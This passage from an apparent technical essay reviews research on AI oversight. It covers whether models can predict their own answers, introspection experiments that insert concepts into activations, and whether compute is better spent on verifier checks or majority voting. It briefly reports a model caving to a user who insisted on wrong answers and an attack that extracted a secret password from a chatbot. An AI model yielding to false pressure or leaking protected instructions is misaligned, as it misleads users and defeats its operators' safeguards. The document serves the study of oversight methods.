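An overseer may need to know how often a system would give an answer, and the results on this were also somewhat encouraging. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and compared how often each feature appeared with the probability the model had predicted. In a test on lists of animals, self-prediction training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 points to 8.7. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, had an average error of 21.3 points.

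A model's predictions also tracked changes in its behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed how it answered other questions. Without further training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This matters for amplification because M changes from one round to the next, and outdated predictions of its answers could be misleading.

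But the models failed on longer answers, which an overseer would most like to avoid recomputing. They couldn't beat the most-common-response rule at predicting whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally working out the start of its answer and then identifying the feature it was asked about. That could work for a one-word answer but not for a story, which a model has to write one word at a time. Binder and colleagues also note that their successful tasks have no practical use, since anyone could run the model to get the answer.

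Even on short answers, accuracy just below 50% is too low for a check. A reproduction check is easier in one respect, because the system sees a complete answer and only has to accept or reject it. *Looking Inward* didn't test that task, so an overseer can't use its figures to estimate how often the system would wrongly accept or reject an answer.

### When a similar model does just as well

When a model predicts its own answers better than another model does, the reason may simply be that the two models are very different. To rule this out, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared nearly identical models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

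Researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, without training them for the task. They measured which of two sentences each model preferred in two ways. They read off the probability the model gave to each sentence, and they asked the model which sentence was better English. They did the same with pairs of words that might continue a text. If a model has special access to its own probabilities, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

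The models tested did not know what they would have answered. One model's replies matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, but a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from similarity alone. On grammar, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, although most models did well against the correct answers whether scored by their replies or by their probabilities.

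This is weaker evidence against reproduction checks than it appears, because Song and colleagues asked which sentence or word was better, not which the model would have produced. Those questions can have different answers, as in the noble gases example. They also point out that larger commercial models might do better. But their result does show that a model's opinion about language is a poor guide to what it would write.

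*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models predict themselves better than they predict others because the predictor and the model being predicted have all the same learned concepts. This explanation fits both studies and doesn't require models to be aware of their internal processes. An overseer doesn't need the model to have such awareness. It would be enough for the model to work out the answer internally without writing it down, as long as the prediction was accurate and took less work than answering. If the advantage comes from similarity, a close copy of the system could predict its answers just as well.

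A model may also predict correctly from the question alone. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as one that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the false statement and the model's stored knowledge each influenced it internally, and asked the model to predict whether the influence was in the low, middle or high group. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a simple classifier to make the same prediction from only the two names in each statement, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifier was right 50% and 55% of the time on the two versions of the task, compared with 46% and 54% for Llama 3 70B.

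The same thing could make a reproduction check look more reliable than it is. If most of the test questions have one well-known answer, a system can accept that answer, reject all others, and appear to know what it would have answered.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models' self-descriptions on nine public benchmarks with an outside view based on how models in general behave. Its subtitle calls language models' self-descriptions "generic", and the paper found no sign that more capable models described themselves better.

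### Confidence that an answer is true

Older research asks models whether they know the answer to a question. Binder and colleagues describe work by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) in which a model, before answering a factual question, estimates the chance that it will answer correctly. The model does well if it correctly answers about 80% of the questions to which it gives an 80% chance. Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether models at the level of GPT-3 could judge their own knowledge better than another model could, and the results were mixed but generally positive.

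An overseer can use this kind of confidence to decide how much to trust a system, but can't tell from it alone which answer the system would give. Suppose a system correctly expects to get a question right 80% of the time, and M answers "Lyon". The system would have given that answer 80% of the time if Lyon is right, but at most 20% of the time, and perhaps never, if Lyon is wrong. So the system has to judge whether Lyon is right before it can use its confidence to answer the overseer's question. If Lyon is wrong, the system also has to know which mistake it would have made.

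### Recognising a word that someone else put there

The 2025 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes the experiment that most resembles a reproduction check. Researchers at Anthropic inserted the word "bread" into a Claude model's reply where it made no sense, then asked the model about it in the next turn. The model said the word was an accident.

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a pattern that stands for a concept by comparing the activations from a text that involves the concept with those from a text that doesn't. The Anthropic team repeated the experiment, this time adding the pattern for bread to the activations from before the inserted word. The model then accepted the word as intentional.

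The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's verdict must have depended partly on what it had computed before "bread" appeared, not only on whether the word fitted the context. This is encouraging for an overseer, because a system that reads the question before M's answer has also done some computing by then, and some of it may relate to what the system was about to say. But the word was part of the model's own turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system would use this computation when the answer comes from elsewhere.

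The second half of the result also shows that changing the activations can turn a "no" into a "yes". That "yes" may have been true, since a model whose activations already represented bread may have been more likely to say the word. But a reproduction check should report what the system would have answered if left alone, and M's answer could change the activations.

The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested. In another experiment, the researchers told models that they might insert a concept and asked whether the models noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the inserted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an insertion, the production models never reported noticing a concept. The paper calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

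Singh and colleagues question what such reports mean. They gave four open models prompts that pushed them towards a concept without tampering with their activations. The models often reported tampering anyway, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They didn't test inserted words, but if the same explanation holds there, a model that says "I didn't mean to say that" might be reporting little more than that the words are strange. A reproduction check that worked this way would reject unusual answers, including some that the system would occasionally give, and accept ordinary answers that the system would never give.

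Research on whether models can recognise whole texts they wrote is no more settled. *Strangers to Themselves* lists two studies in which models recognised their own writing more often than chance, and a third, covering ten models, in which they rarely did. Recognising a text is also a different skill from predicting one's own answer. A model might recognise its style in an essay whose conclusion it would never reach, or fail to recognise a plan it would have proposed because someone else worded it.

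### From one model to an amplified system

Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and the Anthropic team all tested single models, so their results don't establish whether an amplified system can predict what it would have answered. There are reasons to expect this to be harder for an amplified system.

When a single model writes a one-word answer, the whole computation happens in one pass, and a model may be able to carry it out without writing the answer. An amplified system's answer comes from many passes, and no copy of M goes through all of them. A copy that counted the primes between 3,000 and 6,000 doesn't have the total below 8,051 anywhere in its activations. If H is a person, predicting the answer also involves predicting what that person would have asked, and people aren't always good judges of their own thinking. Singh and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research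 in which people made up explanations for their own behaviour.

An amplified system has the advantage that it can keep a written record of how it splits up questions, and H can follow a fixed set of instructions. For the system that tries only the first 1,000 primes, knowing the procedure is enough to predict which factors it would find, so no model needs to introspect.

The overseer could instead ask M alone what Amp(M) would say. Distillation trains M to predict this, so M may be quite good at it. But M's best prediction is the answer it has already given. If M answered "1,010" because it predicted that Amp(M) would say 1,010, it will probably answer "yes" for the same reason when asked whether Amp(M) would agree. The check becomes more independent only when Amp(M) does some of the work of answering the question, as in the one-level check of the prime count.

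An overseer could test this directly by having Amp(M) answer each of a set of questions several times, to measure how often it gives each answer. The overseer would then show fresh runs of Amp(M) some of those answers, along with others it never gave, and ask whether it would have given each one. The test should include correct answers that the system rarely gives and wrong ones that it often gives, because a system that only judges correctness would misjudge both. It should also limit the work allowed for each verdict, so that the system can't solve every question again.

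## Is computing power better spent on checking or on solving again?

A limit on the work matters because a language model can use more computation judging an answer than producing one. When judging a maths solution, a model usually writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and this can take more text than the solution did. An overseer could instead use that computation to solve the question a few more times.

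### Two ways to use the same budget

With majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model solves a question many times and the most common final answer is chosen without checking any of the solutions. The alternative is to solve the question fewer times and have a model, called a generative verifier, read each solution, reason in writing about whether it is right, and finish with a yes or a no. A single verdict is often wrong, so the verifier usually judges each solution several times, and the solution with the highest average score is chosen.

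Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put both methods on one scale. If the same model solves and checks, its computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes. Let *S* be the number of solutions, *V* the number of checks on each, and λ the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Counting one solution as one unit, the total is

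*S* × (1 + λ*V*).

Voting has no checks, so it uses *S* units of compute, one for each solution. Suppose a check is twice as long as a solution and the verifier checks each solution 32 times. Generating and checking each solution then takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units, and four solutions take 260. With the same 260 units, the model could solve the question 260 times and take a vote.

In the earlier notation, one such check takes 2*m* of computing power and a set of 32 takes 64*m*. Solving again takes only *m*, because here M works without the help that makes an amplified system use so much.

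### How much extra compute checking needed

Singhi and colleagues tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on questions from MATH (school competition problems), two years of the AIME, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For the two smallest models, they trained a dedicated verifier. They gave GPT-4o the correct solutions, had it critique the models' solutions, and trained the small models on the critiques that reached the right verdict. The larger models checked solutions without extra training.

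Checking can match voting with fewer solutions, but it takes more compute to do so. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 checks per solution matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. Each solution and its checks took 65 units of compute, so the total was about 16 times as much as for voting. Over all the combinations of solutions and checks that the researchers tried, checking first caught up with voting at 8 times the compute. The other settings show the same pattern.

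| Model and questions | Checker | Compute needed to match voting | Compute needed for the reported gain | Gain over the best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Trained | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | Trained | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | Trained | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | Untrained | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Untrained | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
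| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | Untrained | Not reported | 256× | 2.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, checking needs "up to 8×" the compute to match voting, but the figure for Qwen is 64×. Some of the gains are also tiny in absolute terms. The GPQA test had 64 questions, so a 2.5% gain is one or two questions.

Voting is more accurate than checking when the computing budget is small, because each vote takes little compute. Its advantage disappears at larger budgets because it stops improving; on MATH, its accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions. Checking kept improving and helped most on the hardest problems, where it raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting.

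An overseer who uses checking still has to divide the computing budget between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the budget to the power 0.39. With a budget 100 times larger, the best split has about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks on each.

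These models are all old now, and the multiples probably depend on how good the checker is. The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B needed up to 16 times less compute than the untrained version to reach the same accuracy on MATH, so a better checker could remove much of voting's advantage.

A newer comparison still found no clear winner. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, 2026) studied a system that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language models judge each one, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. It ran on open models with 14 and 20 billion parameters. On 100 GPQA questions, it wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per question, about as many as eight ordinary solutions, so the researchers compared it with a vote among eight solutions that accepted the winning answer only when enough of them agreed.

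Both methods answered 35% of the questions. The certified answers were right 87.6% of the time and the voted ones 82.9%. With so few questions, the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points in voting's favour to 18 in checking's. The checking system also read far more text than the voters did. If reading counts as much as writing, it used enough computing power to produce 19 solutions. With 30 votes, which takes about one and a half times that much computing power, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

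The checking system spent much of its effort on solutions that never reached a judge. In a separate diagnostic run, 52 of the 88 questions it completed ended because the system couldn't put the solution into the required form. An overseer who takes "declined" to mean that a judge found a mistake would be wrong about most of the declined questions.

Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026. The multiples in the table are evidence that checking can use more computing power than it saves, but they may not hold for those models.

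### Right answers that lose the vote

Voting picks the wrong answer when a model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example from the 2024 AIME. Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted one problem 200 times. It answered "1" in 124 attempts and gave the correct answer, 601, in only one. The model then checked its solutions repeatedly. The correct solution passed 98% of its checks, while those that answered "1" passed 36%.

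Over whole tests, choosing among 200 solutions by checking did better than voting among them.

| Test | One solution | Vote among 200 | Vote among 1,000 | Check of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 120 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 73 | 97 |

These columns don't use equal compute. The researchers scored each solution up to 50 times, or up to 10,000 checks per question. If a check is as long as a solution, the total compute equals that of 10,200 solutions. But they report that 10,000 votes did no better than 50 on the AIME, so equal compute probably wouldn't have improved voting there. The scores come from a single run on few AIME questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind current models. But voting levels off regardless of the model's age, because more votes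 only make the most common answer more certain to win.

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions for which at least one solution was right, the checker was fooled less often when it had a larger pool of solutions. A larger pool was more likely to include a right solution that was also clearly argued, and clear arguments are easier to check. The model was poor at finding mistakes unaided, but it did better when it could compare solutions, because the points where two solutions disagree are good places to look for mistakes. Rewriting a solution as a formal proof before judging it also helped.

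Whether voting works depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed as well as how often it is right. Suppose it answers a question correctly in 40% of runs. The right answer wins the vote if the wrong answers are scattered, but it loses if the other 60% of runs all give the same wrong answer, and more votes make that loss more certain. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that records of which runs were right therefore can't be used to predict a vote unless they also show what the wrong answers were.

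Small models often have this problem on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting over 64 solutions raised a Llama model's accuracy on hard science questions from about 25% to 30% but did nothing for a Qwen model. Stopping early when the first eight solutions mostly agreed gave the same accuracy with an average of about 40 to 46 solutions per question. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used signals from a model's first attempt to decide whether to vote at all, which skipped 45% to 99% of the votes and cut compute by 36% to 79%.

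The compute saved could be used to run a stronger system on questions where the vote is close. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) replaced one of seven votes with the answer of a strong verifier that solved the problem itself. When the leading answer was at most two votes ahead, this raised accuracy by 15 points, while a fresh vote from the original source raised it by 4.5. When the lead was three or more, one replacement could not change the winner. The paper calls the stronger model a verifier, but in this test it did the work of an overseer recomputing an answer.

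### Which questions reward checking

A model's checking is useful only if its verdicts contain information that its solutions don't. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of this information the verdicts contain. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored each one once, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the full set. If filtering raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides this by the 40 points of possible improvement, which gives 25%.

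On school maths, the smallest models had no gap under almost every checking method. With the more reliable methods, the relative gap grew with the computation used to train the model. The gap also grew when a stronger model did the checking. It shrank when a stronger model wrote the answers, because that model's mistakes were harder to spot. So an overseer can't assume a checker that works well today will still work once M has improved.

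The gap also fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training models on the answers that passed their own checks. By then the models had learned most of what they could from those checks.

**Factual recall.** On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know who wrote a song has nothing to check the answer against. This explanation should hold for newer models too, unless the checker can look things up.

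In a four-by-four Sudoku, a filled grid is right if it keeps the given digits and no row, column or box repeats one. Checking a grid should be much easier than solving the puzzle, but most models gained nothing from checking, and only the largest benefited. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers through these checks raised this to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen people check maths during training but not Sudoku grids. All the models dated from 2024 or earlier and lacked the usual training to follow instructions, so newer small models may well do better. Still, an overseer saves no work on a task that is easy to check in theory if the checker can't carry out the check.

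**Code with tests** can be checked by a program, as the Blocksworld plans were. Running the tests takes almost no model computation, so λ is close to zero, and writing and testing *S* programs takes about as much computation as only writing them. Voting wouldn't work, since correct programs, like essays, rarely match. However, the comparisons above didn't include programming, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If the model also writes the tests, λ is no longer near zero, and a misreading of the task can end up in both the program and its tests.

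Correct proofs of the same result rarely match, and two proofs that reach the same conclusion may not both be valid. An external language model rejected the reasoning behind 34 of the 105 answers that Gupta and colleagues' system had certified, though 25 of those 34 answers were right. No person or formal proof checker determined which of the model's verdicts were correct, but the model and the system disagreed often enough that a matching answer is weak evidence of a sound argument.

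*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and added a check on whether those flaws were real. The developers rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing its own mistakes before submitting its work. As its proofs became harder to check, they used more computation to verify and label them, then used the labels to improve the verifier without human graders. The resulting model performed strongly in mathematics competitions. This shows that training can make a model's checks useful, but it doesn't compare checking with solving again at equal compute.

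The 2026 paper *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a way to spend a checking budget in which a model proposes specific errors in a solution and then votes on whether each one is real. At every token budget shown, this did at least as well as asking for up to 64 overall verdicts on the same solution.

Checking each step of a proof as the model writes it can save far more computing power than checking the whole proof at the end. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each next step right half the time. Without checks along the way, it completes a correct proof about once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker after each step, it needs two tries per step on average, or 40 in total.

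*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learned checker can produce this kind of improvement, provided that someone can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. The paper treats the checker's two kinds of mistake separately. If the checker rejects a good step, the model tries again, but if it accepts a bad one, everything after that step rests on an error. In the example, a checker that accepts 1% of bad steps would leave at least one bad step in about 18% of finished proofs. Rejecting 1% of good steps would add less than half a try to the total of 40.

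### Repeating the check until an answer passes

For open-ended writing, voting fails for the same reason as for proofs, and there may be no fact that settles which answer is best. An overseer can still rule out particular faults. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, describe a simple procedure for this:

```
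REPEATED CHECKING
    the model writes an answer
    n checkers each approve or reject it independently
    if at least k approve, return the answer
    otherwise discard it and start again
```

Let *b* be the share of the model's answers that are bad, *G* the chance that a good answer gets enough approvals, *B* the chance that a bad one does, and *c* the cost of one check relative to writing one answer. An attempt passes with probability

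*A* = (1 − *b*)*G* + *bB*.

The share of returned answers that are bad is *bB*/*A*, and the average cost is (1 + *nc*)/*A*.

In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved maths problems and then gave in to a user who insisted on wrong answers, often enough that 62% of its final answers were wrong. A single checker approved 73% of right answers and 21% of wrong ones, at 0.29 times the cost of an attempt. If at least three of six checkers must approve an answer, right answers pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 11%. The formulas then predict that about 15% of returned answers will be wrong, at about 6.5 times the cost of an unchecked answer, and the experiment found 15.6% and 6.61 times. The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but only three fits its predictions and results. With four, the formulas give 3.7% wrong at 8.8 times the cost.

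Majority voting would not have helped here. If every wrong answer was the one the user insisted on, a vote among seven attempts would be wrong about 75% of the time and use slightly more computing power than the checks. But the checkers had an advantage because they saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's objection. The model had solved the problem correctly almost every time before the user objected, so solving it again without showing the objection would have used less computing power than checking and been more accurate.

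In the second test, which had no such shortcut, a customer-service chatbot was given a password to keep secret. One attack got GPT-3.5 to reveal it in 22% of replies. Six checkers cut the failure rate to 3.2%. By the compute formula, each returned reply took about 11 times as much computation as an unchecked one.

Watts and Sokol calculate that adding checkers could cut the failure rate to one in a trillion, using 109 times the original computing power in the maths test and 160 times in the password test. They extrapolate from at most 100 sampled answers per test. The result holds only if some good answer has a higher approval rate than every bad one, and a small sample can't rule out a rare bad answer that nearly every checker approves. If such an answer exists, a stricter threshold filters out good answers faster than it filters out the bad one.

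### Learning from solutions or from verdicts

The choice between solving and checking also comes up in training. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that learns by copying *n* correct solutions from an expert with one that learns from verdicts on *n* of its own attempts. This is closer to the comparison between imitative and approval-based amplification. Despite its title, the paper doesn't compare verification with majority voting.

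The model may write up to *H* tokens per question and scores higher the sooner it reaches the right answer. In the worst case, copying falls short of the best available expert by an amount that grows like *H*/√*n*. With verdicts, the shortfall grows no faster than *H*/*n*. If *H* and *n* both quadruple, *H*/√*n* doubles and *H*/*n* stays the same.

The proof relies on two assumptions about the model before training. Its solutions must vary a lot in how quickly they reach the answer, which makes them hard to copy. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its average, or there would be nothing good to reward. Both assumptions seemed to hold for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. There, choosing among solutions with a trained verifier matched copying while using an eighth of the tokens to answer. Copying did better on problems where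 the solutions varied little.

Two further conditions make the result hard to apply to amplification. The expert has to stay close to the model being trained, but Amp(M) is meant to be much better than M. The theorem also counts a solution and a verdict as one example each, although an overseer can need far more computing power for one than for the other.

### What carries over to "Would you give this answer?"

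In nearly all these studies, the checker judges whether an answer is correct. Majority voting is closer to a reproduction check, because it shows how often the system gives each answer. In the AIME example, an accurate reproduction check would favour "1", which Gemini gave in 62% of its runs, over the correct answer, 601. So the gains from finding rare correct answers apply only to quality checks.

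The findings about computing work carry over better. Suppose the amplified system writes out its reasoning for each verdict, and this takes λ times as much work as solving the question. With *V* verdicts, *C* is λ*V* × *R*, so if comparing answers takes almost no work, the check saves work only when λ*V* is less than 1. In Singhi and colleagues' experiments, λ was 1 or 2, based on the maximum lengths they allowed, so even a single verdict would save nothing. In Watts and Sokol's maths test, λ was 0.29, so up to three verdicts would save work.

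For an amplified system, λ could be much smaller. Solving a question may take hundreds of calls to M, while judging an answer might take a handful if the answer shows where to look. None of these experiments measured λ for such a system, but an overseer could measure it by recording the computing power used for solving and for judging on a sample of questions.
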